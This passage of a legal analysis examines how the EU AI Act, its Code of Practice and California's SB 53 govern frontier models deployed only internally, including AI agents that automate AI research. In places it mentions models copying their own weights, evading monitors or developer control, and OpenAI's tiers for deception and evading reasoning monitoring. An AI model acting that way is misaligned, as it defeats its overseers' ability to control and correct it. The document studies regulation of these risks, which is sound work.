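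Oddly, the Act attaches almost no system-level duties to an agent that helps to design its own successor, but will attach many to a tool for sorting CVs. The system route therefore matters mainly because it can trigger duties for the model inside the agent. If putting the agent into service also places the model on the market, the company takes on the duties for GPAI models, including those for systemic risk, because the model was trained with more than 10^25 operations.

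Pistillo uses this to argue from the structure of the Act. If it covered internal systems except those built on GPAI models, it would regulate a company's weaker internal models but not its strongest ones. He acknowledges, citing the commentators Van Eecke and Regenhardt, that the duties for GPAI models may be a lighter version of those for systems, which would make the gap less surprising. This explanation works for ordinary GPAI models but is less convincing for those with systemic risk, which the Act subjects to additional duties because they are so capable.

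### The exclusions for research

The company could still argue that the Act does not apply because the agent does research. Article 2(6) excludes systems and models "specifically developed and put into service" for scientific research and development as their "sole purpose". A model trained for general use does not qualify, even if the company later reserves it for research, because it was not "specifically developed" for that purpose. Nor does a model that also drafts contracts, because research is not its only purpose. Under Recital 25, any other system used for research and development stays within the Act. The recital also treats "product-oriented" research separately from scientific research.

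The Act doesn't define scientific research or product-oriented research, so Pistillo draws on REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, which makes a similar distinction. Under REACH, scientific research takes place under controlled conditions and involves less than a tonne of a substance a year. Product-oriented research includes improving a production process in a pilot plant or in full production. Pistillo derives two factors to consider from this distinction, the scale of the research and its purpose.

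Some AI models would qualify as purely scientific on both counts. Pistillo gives the example of "model organisms", which researchers train to show dangerous behaviour so that they can study it. He also mentions models built for mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer a neural network's computations. In one such project, OpenAI trained models with an architecture similar to the outdated GPT-2 and forced most of their weights to zero, which made the computations easier to separate. Google DeepMind helped build another purely scientific model, which simulates how a fruit fly walks and flies. Research into using graphics processors more efficiently would instead count as product-oriented, because it improves how a company makes its models.

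The comparison with chemicals is limited, because a tonne has no obvious equivalent in computing and some pure science, such as the Large Hadron Collider, is enormous. The EU's data protection law is closer to AI in its subject, and it favours developers. Recital 159 of the General Data Protection Regulation interprets scientific research broadly to include technological development, applied research and privately funded research. Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025), a summary of the memorandum, accepts that the Commission might also choose a wider interpretation that includes very large-scale research.

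Purpose is just as hard to determine. A team may develop a new way for models to learn with no product in mind, and the company may build its next commercial model around the idea a few years later.

Our coding agent may not qualify even under the broad meaning, because the "sole purpose" requirement still applies and the agent's purpose is to help build something for sale. Kwon and Casper likewise conclude that speeding up commercial model development should not qualify, but they rely heavily on Pistillo here, so their argument is not independent of Pistillo's.

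The company could also argue that it built the *agent* specifically for research, even though the *model* inside it is general-purpose. Article 2(6) refers to "AI systems or AI models", and Pistillo leaves open whether the exemption applies if only one of them qualifies. But the agent would still need a scientific purpose, and writing code for next year's product is a commercial purpose.

Article 2(8) excludes any research, testing or development activity on a system or model "prior to their being placed on the market or put into service". This exclusion covers the company's work on its next model, which isn't on the market yet, but doesn't obviously cover the agent that does the work, even though everything the agent does is development activity. In the same way, a welding robot is in service even when the car it helps to build is still a prototype. Recital 25 supports this reading, since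 it preserves the duties for any system that a company puts into service as a result of exempt research.

The agent's own testing may have no clear end. Kwon and Casper describe internal models that move gradually from experiment to everyday reliance, with no single moment that counts as deployment. The same session can produce useful code for the company and data for improving the model that wrote it. Pistillo adds that it is unclear whether the exclusion covers all planning, pre-training and later fine-tuning before deployment, or only some of it. A developer that wants to stay within Article 2(8) has an incentive to keep calling a model experimental, but the label becomes less believable as more people depend on the model's output.

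### How much weight the recitals can bear

Pistillo's strongest argument for coverage is that it gives every provision a function. On this reading, the Act excludes research before deployment and models and systems built purely for science, and it covers any other model or system once a company starts using it, whether or not it has customers.

He also finds support in the concerns of the Act's drafters. Recital 110 mentions risks from models training other models, and the Code of Practice lists the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk. It would be strange to single out that ability and then ignore internal deployment, where developers mostly use it. But released models can automate research too, and the Code applies only to models that the Act already covers. So although these passages are good evidence of what worried the drafters, they are poor evidence of how far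 the drafters extended the law.

A lawyer for the developer would start with Article 2(1)(a), which gives systems two triggers and models only one. Both appear in the same sentence, so the difference is unlikely to be a drafting mistake. The integration sentence does the most to close that gap, but it is in a recital, which can't override an article.

Pistillo relies on this rule too. Recital 109 would exempt people who develop *or* use models for scientific research from the duties for GPAI models. Article 2(6) requires a model to be both developed and used for that purpose, so he rejects the recital's looser wording, citing seven judgments of the Court of Justice from 1998 to 2025. A developer can cite the same judgments against Recital 97.

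The developer can make the same arguments about the definition of a GPAI model. Article 3(63) excludes models used for research before they are placed on the market. Recital 97 excludes them only if research is their "sole purpose", but the word "sole" does not appear in the article's exclusion. A company that uses its unreleased model mostly for research but occasionally to help its legal department would rely on the article's wording.

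The two recitals differ, though, because Recital 109 contradicts a condition in Article 2(6), while Recital 97 explains when a model counts as placed on the market, which Articles 3(9) and 3(10) leave fairly open. The Court of Justice has accepted that a recital "may cast light on the interpretation to be given to a legal rule", in a judgment that Pistillo also cites. The dispute comes down to whether a model can be on the market when no outsider has ever received it. Recital 97 can confirm that reading if the wording of the articles allows it, but otherwise the recital would be changing what the articles mean.

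On the articles alone, the developer has the stronger argument about the model. The Commission's position has some support because the exemption for internal processes would be pointless if internal models never counted, and it is hard to predict which argument the Court would find more persuasive. The coding agent is in a different position because it is a system, and "own use" of a system is written into an article, so covering it does not depend on a recital. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, advises companies not to assume that a model is out of scope because it stays in-house, which is sensible while the law is this unsettled.

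### Is writing the next model's code "essential"?

If the recital and guidelines carry enough weight, our company's position depends on whether the agent's work is "essential" for providing a product. Neither text defines "essential". The European Commission's general FAQ repeats the example almost word for word and adds no explanation.

The company would say that the agent saves time but is not essential, because engineers could write training code by hand, as they did for years, or use an older model that is already on sale. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind coding agent that Pistillo mentions, is a similar case. Google DeepMind says it improved the efficiency of Google's data centres, chip design and AI training, including the training of the language models that AlphaEvolve itself runs on. Google was already providing products before it had AlphaEvolve, so the agent was not essential to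 providing them.

But in both texts "essential" describes the process, not the model, so the company is answering the wrong question. Writing training code is essential for providing the next model because there is no next model without that code, whether AI writes 5% of it or 95%. High shares of AI-written code, such as those Anthropic reports, make a company look dependent on its internal models, but on this reading the Commission wouldn't need them, because it wouldn't have to prove that the company couldn't manage without its agent.

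Taken literally, this reading is far too broad. Payroll would be an essential process, because a company that stops paying its staff will soon be unable to provide anything to customers. If a model that checks payslips counted as placed on the market for that reason, the exemption would cover almost nothing. A court would probably look for a closer connection and might count only processes that make, run or directly shape what the customer receives. That test would include training code but not payroll, although a payroll model in Dublin might still count because its mistakes affect employees' rights.

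The word "providing" is harder to interpret. On one reading, the company provides today's chatbot but is only developing the next model, which customers won't receive for months, if ever. Code that keeps the chatbot running would then be essential for providing a product, while code for its successor would be research until the successor goes on sale. The wording gives this reading some support, since the Act uses the word "development" elsewhere to refer to that stage.

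However, a company has to develop a product before it can provide it, and a business that sells one model after another has to develop the next one to keep providing anything. The narrow meaning would also let a company keep its strongest model in the research department indefinitely and use it to build one commercial product after another, without the Act ever covering that model. A court that interprets the Act in light of its purpose would hesitate to accept this.

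The stage of the work also matters. Once the company has set a budget and a release date for the next model, the training code is as closely tied to the product as a factory's tooling is to a car. Exploratory experiments are much harder to call essential to any particular product, since many lead nowhere. A developer that sells nothing and has no plans to do so has an even stronger argument against coverage, because it provides nothing to third parties.

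A process can also count without being essential, if it affects people's rights. Kwon and Casper describe how companies might use frontier systems internally to moderate content or analyse private data on users' behaviour. They quote Elon Musk's plan for the model Grok to read every post and watch every video, more than 100 million a day, to match users with content. If an unreleased model did this for a social network with European users, it would directly shape the service and very likely affect those users' rights.

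The table shows how the Commission's wording applies to one unreleased model used for several tasks, if staff in the Union have access to it and the Commission's interpretation is correct.

| What the model does | Essential for a product or service? | Affects rights in the Union? | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixes code in a chatbot already on sale | Yes | Not usually | Placed on the market |
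| Writes training code for a planned commercial model | Probably, though "providing" is open to dispute | Not usually | Probably placed on the market |
| Runs exploratory experiments with no product in view | Probably not | Not usually | Probably exempt |
| Summarises staff meetings | No | Not usually | Exempt |
| Ranks applicants for a job in Dublin | Probably not | Yes | Placed on the market |

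So the training code is probably essential, but much depends on the assumption about staff in the Union. The Commission's example doesn't specify where the internal process must take place, while Article 2(1)(a) applies only if the company places the model on the market *in the Union*. If only the engineers in San Francisco had access to the agent, the company's one link with Europe would be a product it hadn't released yet. It would take a bold reading to find that the internal model was already on the Union market when nobody in the Union could use it.

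### Changes since the 2025 guidelines

The Digital Omnibus of July 2026 did not resolve these questions. The changes Mondaq lists concern deadlines for high-risk systems and watermarking, a ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without their consent, overlaps with other product laws, and enforcement. None redefines "placing on the market" or "putting into service", or changes the research exclusions.

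The Commission's newer guidance deals mostly with other subjects. It published draft guidelines on classifying high-risk systems on 19 May 2026 and adopted final guidelines on transparency on 20 July. Its publication page dates the guidelines on general-purpose AI models to 18 July 2025. An update by the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), reproduced on Mondaq, gives 18 July 2026, but this is probably a mistake in the year, not a new version.

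The Commission can now act on its interpretation. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to providers of GPAI models on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers took effect. If such a request concerned an unreleased model, the developer would have to hand over the information or argue that the Act doesn't cover the model, and that argument could reach the Court of Justice.

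## What EU rules ask of a developer before a model is released

A developer that plans to sell a model in the EU has duties under the AI Act long before the first sale. Pistillo warns against confusing these duties with the question of whether the Act covers a model that never goes on sale. The Act will eventually apply to a model bound for the European market, so the main questions are when the duties begin and how far they apply while only staff can use the model.

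Article 3(3) of the AI Act defines the provider of a GPAI model as someone who develops it and "places it on the market", which a company still training its model hasn't yet done. But Recital 112 says that "providers" can know before training ends whether a model will meet the compute threshold, so lawmakers evidently had companies that are still training in mind. The European Commission takes the same view in its guidelines and expects a notification from anyone training, or planning to train, a model with systemic risk "with a view to placing it on the market". A company that hasn't decided whether to release its model could therefore argue that it doesn't have to notify the Commission yet.

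Article 55 sets the main duties for GPAI models with systemic risk. The provider must evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack. Recitals 114 and 115 refer to risk and security work along the "entire model lifecycle", which in the Commission's view begins with the large pre-training run. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, relied on this in October 2026 when defending the Act's ability to keep up with the technology.

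Most of the detail comes from the voluntary Code of Practice. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) turns Article 55 into ten commitments, each divided into numbered "measures". Suppose a developer that has signed the Code approves a compute budget of 5 x 10^26 operations on 1 March 2027. It trains the model from 1 April to 9 July, lets staff use it from then on, and puts it on sale in the EU on 1 October. If the developer takes all the time allowed at each step, its calendar looks like this.

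| Date | What the developer does | Rule | Where the rule is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 March 2027 | Notifies the Commission | Within two weeks of learning that the model will reach 10^25 operations | Article 52(1) of the Act |
| 12 April | Confirms its safety and security framework | Within four weeks of notifying, and at least two weeks before market placement | Code, Measure 1.1 |
| 19 April | Gives the AI Office the unredacted framework | Within five business days of confirming it | Code, Measure 1.4 |
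| 1 April to 1 October | Assesses and reduces risks | Continuously, with a full assessment before market placement | Article 55; Code, Measure 1.2 |
| 1 October | Gives the AI Office the Model Report | By market placement, or up to 15 business days later in some cases | Code, Measure 7.7 |
| 1 April 2028 | Updates the Model Report | At least every six months for its most capable models on the market | Code, Measure 7.6 |

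Only the two-week notification deadline is in the Act itself. A company that hasn't signed the Code must still comply with Article 55, but the other dates don't bind it.

### Notification

The Commission expects the developer to estimate the total compute before the large pre-training run starts. In its notification, the developer gives the estimate to two significant figures and explains the method. An error of up to 30% is acceptable. An error of that size wouldn't change whether a run 50 times over the threshold has to be notified, but it could for one planned at 9 x 10^24 FLOP. A developer whose estimate is below the threshold has to keep tracking its actual and expected compute, and notify the Commission if it later expects to reach the threshold.

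If the developer uses the notification to contest the presumption of systemic risk, it has to supply the evidence, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. The Commission won't accept safeguards as a reason, because a dangerous model with good filters is still dangerous and needs continued assessment. It would probably also reject the argument that only the developer's own employees have access, since restricting access is a safeguard too.

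If a developer fails to notify the Commission when required, the Commission can designate the model as having systemic risk and may fine the developer. But it first has to find out that the model exists, which is much harder before release. The AI Office also encourages informal contact during training, but this is voluntary.

### The safety and security framework

The framework is a company-wide document describing how the developer finds, measures and reduces systemic risks. In the example, it is due twelve days into a hundred-day training run, so the developer has to write it before knowing what the model can do. A company that already has a framework reviews it at least every 12 months, and sooner if it has reason to think the framework is no longer adequate. A serious near miss or a change in how the company develops its models could be such a reason.

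Measure 1.1 requires signatories to take into account the models they are "developing, making available on the market, and/or using", so internal models affect what goes into the framework. The framework sets out when the developer will run extra tests during a model's life, what level of risk it accepts, what safeguards it would need at each level, and who is responsible. It also includes the developer's estimate of when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier reached by its existing models. This forecast may be the most useful part for a regulator trying to follow internal development, although the developer can give a broad range.

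### Assessment before release

Under Measure 1.2, a signatory runs "lighter-touch" evaluations, such as automated tests, during development at trigger points it chooses. It can define these by time, training compute, stage of development, who has access or what tools the model can use. It must carry out a full assessment only before placing the model on the market and when certain later changes occur, although worrying results from the lighter tests should lead to a deeper assessment.

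In the example, staff could therefore use the model for twelve weeks with only the lighter tests. The developer could make the first day of internal use a trigger point, and the reference to user access suggests that the drafters had something like this in mind, but the Code doesn't require it.

Measure 4.2 is much stricter. A signatory may proceed with developing, making available or *using* a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. The Code's glossary defines use to include the signatory's own use. If our developer concludes in July that the risks are unacceptable, it must stop running the model in-house until it has reduced them to an acceptable level, even if it is preparing a safer version for customers.

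The weakness is that the developer applies its own criteria. For each of the main systemic risks, it has to define measurable tiers based on what models can do, including at least one that the model hasn't reached, and add a safety margin. Kwon and Casper think this lets a company present its internal environment as low-risk and so use fewer safeguards there. The Code gives some support for doing so, because safety measures are supposed to take account of the model's "release and distribution strategy". But under its glossary, a risk assessment generally covers the most advanced versions of a model and those with few or no safeguards, so a developer can't assess only the public version and ignore the helpful-only one its researchers use.

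The developer could raise the more basic objection that an internal model creates no systemic risk at all. Article 3(65) limits the term to risks that have a significant impact on the Union market and "can be propagated at scale across the value chain", and a model without customers has no obvious value chain. But the definition also counts reasonably foreseeable effects on public safety and security, and stolen weights or an agent that attacks other companies' computers could spread harm widely even if the model is never sold. For a model due to go on sale in October, the objection is weak anyway, because the assessment has to take the planned release into account.

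The security duties depend least on release. Under Commitment 6, the signatory must protect the model throughout its lifecycle, until the weights are published for download or securely deleted. It must consider threats from insiders, which under the glossary can include AI models, such as a model that copies its own weights out of secure storage. Protection can start lower and increase as the model becomes more capable. A model less capable than one that anyone can already download is exempt, but a new frontier model won't qualify.

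### Automated AI research as a source of risk

Appendix 1.3 of the Code lists automated AI research only as a possible source of systemic risk, so it doesn't by itself limit how much research a model may do. The listing matters because every signatory has to assess the risk of loss of control, and the Code's description of that risk mentions self-improvement and "autonomously creating or improving AI models or AI systems". The other three risks that every signatory has to assess are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation.

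A signatory whose model can do a large part of its researchers' work therefore has to consider what this means for human control. Several of the other listed sources also fit internal deployment fairly well, including access to tools, other AI models and computing power, and a low level of human oversight. But the Code sets no level of automation at which a developer has to stop, and the developer chooses the tiers here as well.

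On 16 November 2026, the AI Office presented a review of technological developments, including AI R&D automation, to the AI Act's Advisory Forum, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

### The Model Report

The AI Office first learns about a particular model in detail from the Safety and Security Model Report. The report contains the results of all evaluations relevant to the systemic risks, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each, and a detailed justification for treating the risks as acceptable. A developer that needs more time can deliver the full report up to 15 business days late, provided the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith and receives an interim version without delay. In the example, the extended deadline would be 22 October, three weeks after customers got the model.

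Measure 7.1 requires the developer to describe how the model has been used and will be used, "including its use in the development, oversight, and/or evaluation of models". If staff had spent the summer using the model to write training code for its successor, the October report would have to disclose this. Under Measure 7.3, the developer also outlines how it intends to improve the model over the next six months, including with the help of other AI models, and how its future and more advanced models may differ from the current ones.

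The developer has to provide all of this only when it places the model on the market. Between July and October, the AI Office would have a compute estimate and a general framework, and would hear about serious incidents, but it wouldn't automatically receive any test results. If the developer cancelled the release in September, it would never have to submit the report. Kwon and Casper conclude that for models kept inside a company, European regulators mainly receive the framework, which the Code calls a "high-level description".

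A developer with other models on the market has to include its plans for more advanced models in its reports on the models already on the market. The AI Office can therefore learn some information about an internal model, though only in outline.

The conclusion also depends on what counts as placing a model on the market. If the Commission is right that using a model for essential internal processes counts, the report could be due when that use begins in July. Kwon and Casper accept Pistillo's argument that most internal models in practical use count as placed on the market, which is hard to reconcile with their view that regulators receive little more than the framework for such models. But a developer will probably interpret market placement more narrowly and report in October, so Kwon and Casper are likely to be right about what regulators will see in practice.

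### Internal versions of a released model

After a release, the developer usually keeps training the model, and the newest version may again be available only to staff. Under the Commission's guidelines, that version is still the same model, since any further development by the provider after the large pre-training run, whether before or after market placement, is part of one lifecycle. The Article 55 duties therefore continue to apply to the internal version, even if no customer ever gets it.

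By contrast, a new large pre-training run starts a new model. A company could have two equally capable models in-house, one developed further from a released model and one trained from scratch that it doesn't intend to sell. The Act would cover the first, but whether it covers the second depends on the unsettled question of whether it applies to models that are never released.

A developer could dispute the Commission's approach, because Recital 97 accepts that companies may modify or fine-tune models "into new models". Under the guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model generally becomes the provider of a new one if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the original developer used the same amount of compute for reinforcement learning, the Commission would still treat the result as the same model. The difference is reasonable, because a developer could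 otherwise escape its duties by training its model a little longer.

Distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher", is harder to classify. Suppose a developer trains a teacher with 5 x 10^26 operations and never releases it. The developer then uses 2 x 10^24 operations to generate private training data with the teacher and 6 x 10^24 to train the student, which it sells. Under the guidelines, the student's total includes generating the data but not training the teacher, so it is 8 x 10^24, just below the threshold. The student could still have systemic risk if its capabilities match those of the most advanced models.

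The sale also brings the *teacher* under the Act only if teacher and student are the same model. The guidelines interpret "model" broadly because it is hard to say where a model begins and ends, and they list distillation as one reason for this difficulty. But their rules on counting compute leave open whether teacher and student count as one model. The answer matters a great deal to a developer that sells small models and keeps the large ones for itself.

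If the internal version is the same model as the released one, Measure 7.6 may require an updated Model Report. Reasons for an update include a material change in the model's capabilities, tools or use. Connecting a released model to the company's training cluster could qualify, even though nothing changes for customers. Kwon and Casper object that the developer decides what is material and could treat each of many small improvements as too minor to report. A six-monthly update requirement limits this problem. It applies to the developer's most capable models on the market if their capabilities have changed at all, unless an exception applies, such as when a more capable model will go on the market within a month. A model that has never been on the market has no regular deadline for updates.

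Under the Code, outside evaluators should get access to the most capable version of the model on the market and to a counterpart with the fewest safeguards, but the Code does not guarantee them access to a stronger version that only staff can use.

The Commission's broad view of the lifecycle can also help developers, because the guidelines apply the August 2027 deadline for models released before August 2025 to each model's whole lifecycle. A much improved internal version of one of these models can therefore fall under the later deadline.

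### Signatories, other developers and fines

Kroet (2025) reported in August that 26 companies were among the first to sign the Code. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* later listed 21 signatories of the whole Code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI. xAI has signed only the Safety and Security chapter, the relevant one here. Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek are not on the list. The Safety and Security chapter has little practical effect for many signatories, since its drafters assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have systemic-risk duties, according to a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu.

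Articles 52 and 55 also bind companies that haven't signed the Code. These companies have to show by other means that they comply, and the Commission suggests a "gap analysis" comparing their own measures with those in the Code. They can also expect more requests for information and for access to their models throughout the models' lifecycle. So Meta could choose its own schedule for a framework or a Model Report, but would have to explain to the AI Office why its approach was adequate.

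If a company signs the Code, supervision focuses on whether it keeps to the Code, and the Commission may reduce a fine because of the commitments the company has carried out. Signing doesn't guarantee that a company complies with the Act, and the Code says that even following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers of GPAI models up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher, the same maximum as under the transparency rules. A company with a turnover of 20 billion euros could be fined up to 600 million. The Commission can also demand safety measures or order a recall, and Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that it can evaluate models before their release. A recall has no effect on a model that has never left the company, so before release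 the Commission has to rely on fines and its power to demand safety measures.

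## What California's SB 53 requires for internal use

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to anyone who has trained a frontier model or started to train one, and the definition doesn't depend on customers, sales or release. A company that trained a model with 5 x 10^26 operations would be a frontier developer even if it later deleted the weights. Under the EU Act, by contrast, a dispute about an unreleased model starts with whether its developer has placed it on the market.

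A frontier model must also be a foundation model, meaning one that was trained on a broad data set, has a general design and can be adapted to many tasks. A model that only forecasts the weather would fall outside the law however much computing power its developer used.

### Who has which duties

Most of the duties on internal use apply only to large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, including that of their affiliates. The revenue can come from any source, so a frontier developer that earns it from advertising or older models has the full set of duties for a new model that it keeps internal.

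Suppose a laboratory sells nothing and uses three billion dollars from investors to train a frontier model purely for its own research. It is a frontier developer, but it doesn't have to publish a framework or send anyone its assessments of internal use, because investment isn't revenue. An investor's own revenue would count only if there were a relationship of control between the investor and the laboratory. Safe Superintelligence, which plans to release nothing before its final product, could be in this position if it trained a model above the threshold.

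This result is odd because a developer that keeps everything in-house may escape the duties that concern internal use. The Legislature wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", but this laboratory would be small only in its sales. An earlier version of the bill set the revenue threshold at 100 million dollars, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators, but that would also have missed a company without revenue. The Department of Technology could raise the problem in its yearly recommendations, which under the statute are meant to keep the definition aimed at "well-resourced" developers, because a company can have plenty of capital and no sales.

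| Duty | Who has it | Does it apply while only staff use the model? |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework and follow it | Large frontier developers | Yes |
| Send Cal OES summaries of internal-use assessments | Large frontier developers | Yes |
| Publish a transparency report with basic facts about the model | All frontier developers | No |
| Add summaries of risk assessments to that report | Large frontier developers | No |
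| Make no materially false statements about catastrophic risk | All frontier developers | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents | All frontier developers | Yes |

### What counts as a catastrophic risk

The framework and the summaries both cover catastrophic risk, so the definition of that term determines what a developer has to look for in its internal models. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss.

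The harm has to come from a single incident in which the model does at least one of three things:

- It gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- It acts without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack, or to do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

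Because development, storage and use stand beside deployment in this definition, a developer can't treat the risk as zero until customers arrive.

The definition excludes risks from information that people could already find in much the same form outside a foundation model. It also excludes lawful federal government activity and harm to which the model did not materially contribute. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count as damage to property.

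Stix and colleagues describe two scenarios, loss of control and a secret concentration of power, and the definition fits the first much better. An internal model that works around its monitors is evading its developer's control. But if an executive directs the model in a series of cyberattacks, the model is obeying its user, and the executive's direction may count as human oversight. The second scenario might meet the definition only if the model also helped to make a weapon.

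Automated AI research isn't on SB 53's list, although the EU's Code of Practice names it as a possible source of risk. A model that doubles the speed of its developer's research is a catastrophic risk under SB 53 only if the developer can foresee it contributing to a single disaster of the required size. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment, lists AI that fully automates AI research among the problems California still has to address.

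### The published framework

A large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a frontier AI framework. Three of the ten topics it must cover directly concern unreleased models. The developer must describe how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight mechanisms (section 22757.12(a)(10)). It must also describe how it reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when it decides to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally" (section 22757.12(a)(4)), and how it protects unreleased weights from theft or tampering by insiders or outsiders (section 22757.12(a)(7)).

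These provisions require the framework to describe how the developer *approaches* reviewing its assessments and safeguards before it uses a model extensively. The developer can do this once, in general terms, for all its models. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) goes further than this wording and interprets the provisions to mean that, before a company uses a model extensively, the framework must explain which assessments and safeguards are in place and why the company thinks they are adequate. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, however, the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" and developers explain "whether and how" they deal with catastrophic risks. An earlier version would have required them to describe their testing procedures "in specific detail", but legislators struck out those words, as the marked-up drafts in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) show.

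SB 53 requires a developer to follow its own framework, however general the framework is. A company that promises a full assessment before more than 50 employees use a new model breaks the law if it skips the assessment, while a promise to assess "where appropriate" commits it to very little. This gives companies a reason to write vaguely, and the main pressure to be specific comes from outsiders who read the frameworks and complain.

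A developer can also change its promises without anyone's permission. It must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days, but it can do so after the change takes effect. For example, a company that limits access to a model to 50 employees could drop that limit on 1 July, give all 3,000 employees access that afternoon, and publish the change and its justification on 31 July.

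### When internal use is "extensive"

The statute doesn't define "extensively". The number of employees with access is not a very good measure, because a few people can direct many AI agents. Ten researchers, for example, might each direct 500 agents that write training code around the clock. Since "extensively" describes the use rather than the users, the natural reading includes the work of all 5,000 agents. A court might also consider how much computing power the model consumes, what it has permission to do, and how much the company relies on it.

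Paragraph (a)(4) ties the review to a decision, but internal use can also grow without one, through many small requests for access that spread a model from one team to the whole company. SB 53 doesn't require a developer to name a trigger for the review in its framework, but a careful developer would name one, such as the first use outside the team that trained the model.

No state agency has clear authority to settle what counts as extensive use. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the final bill removed the Attorney General's rulemaking power and relied instead on the Department of Technology's recommendations to legislators. Those recommendations cover only three definitions (frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer). Cal OES may issue regulations under the statute only to recognise equivalent federal rules on incident reporting. The courts would therefore have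 to decide. They must construe the statute liberally to achieve its purposes, so they would probably count the ten researchers and their 5,000 agents as extensive use.

The missing definition of "extensively" matters less than it might, because (a)(10) applies to internal use on any scale. A developer's approach to internal risk has to cover even a model that five people use. The term affects only when the developer has to review its assessments and safeguards before going further.

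### Summaries for Cal OES

Under section 22757.12(d), a large frontier developer must send Cal OES "a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk resulting from internal use" every three months. "Any" could mean every assessment the developer carries out, or an assessment if there is one. Under either reading, a developer that has not carried out an assessment has no summary to send.

The framework partly closes this gap. A developer must describe in its framework how it assesses the risks of internal use, and then follow that process. But the developer still decides how often to assess those risks and for which models. If it commits to one assessment of internal use a year, it may have only one to summarise, whatever its reporting schedule.

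The statute doesn't list what a summary must contain. As worded, it doesn't require a summary to include the model's name, its training compute or the number of staff who use it. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, the web page that links to the reporting portal, repeats the statutory duty without adding guidance.

The developer can also replace the three-month interval with "another reasonable schedule" by informing Cal OES in writing. A longer interval can delay a summary until months after the model's release. For example, the model in the EU calendar finishes training on 9 July 2027, goes into use by staff that day and goes on sale on 1 October. If its developer assesses the risks in July and sends summaries at the end of each calendar quarter, Cal OES first learns of the assessment on 30 September, 83 days after internal use began and one day before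 the release. If the developer reports only in June and December, Cal OES learns of it at the end of the year, three months after the release. A half-yearly schedule might be reasonable for a company whose models change slowly, but would be hard to defend for one that trains a new model every few months.

The public transparency report is due only when a developer deploys a model to a third party. The developer would have to publish it by 1 October. The report contains basic facts such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and any general restrictions on use. A large developer also summarizes its risk assessments, their results, how outside evaluators were involved and the other steps it took under its framework. It can put all of this in the system card that companies usually publish.

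If the developer cancelled the release in September, it would never have to publish the transparency report, but it would still have to send summaries to Cal OES. California goes further here than the EU. Under the Code of Practice, a developer that cancels a release doesn't have to submit a Model Report, unless the Commission is right that some internal use already counts as placing the model on the market.

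The public can't see the summaries. They are exempt from California's Public Records Act, and Cal OES must restrict them to staff with a specific need to know. The Assembly committee lists the removal of internal-use assessments from public disclosure among the changes legislators made in response to the bill's opponents. Some secrecy is sensible, since a detailed account of how a model got past its monitors could help an attacker. The statute requires Cal OES to review developers' incident reports and publish aggregated information about incidents every year. But it has no equivalent requirement for the summaries, so Californians may never learn how many Cal OES received.

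### What developers have promised

How strict the duties are in practice depends largely on what developers write in their frameworks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) is both its SB 53 framework and the public summary of its framework under the EU Code. Its risk assessment covers models that OpenAI has deployed externally and, for the risk that a model circumvents oversight, "in some cases internally".

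OpenAI's sentence is narrower than (a)(10), which gives circumvention of oversight as one example of a risk from internal use. An employee who uses a model without safeguards to design a pathogen would also create such a risk, but the sentence doesn't cover it. The company also doesn't specify which internal cases it means.

Other passages fill part of the gap. A model "may be approved for continued development and internal use" if the remaining risk is acceptable, which implies that someone at OpenAI makes that decision. The company encrypts the weights of unreleased models, restricts and logs access to them, and by default runs models in sandboxes with limited outgoing connections. If the risk is too high, the model "is not deployed" without further safeguards, but the framework doesn't say that staff must stop using it. The framework also doesn't mention extensive internal use or the summaries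 for Cal OES. It didn't have to mention the summaries, but because it doesn't describe extensive use, it is hard to tell when the review under (a)(4) would take place.

SB 53 also lets each developer define its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's three tiers for loss of control are the most relevant to internal use:

| Tier | How capable the model is | How well it can deceive or evade |
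|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reliably completes complex tasks, but falls short of expert humans | Deceives in narrow scenarios when heavily prompted |
| 2 | Roughly matches an expert on long, complex projects | Reliably evades many kinds of detection, including monitoring of its written reasoning |
| 3 | Surpasses the best experts on most complex projects | Monitoring can't reliably detect or rule out that it is evading human control |

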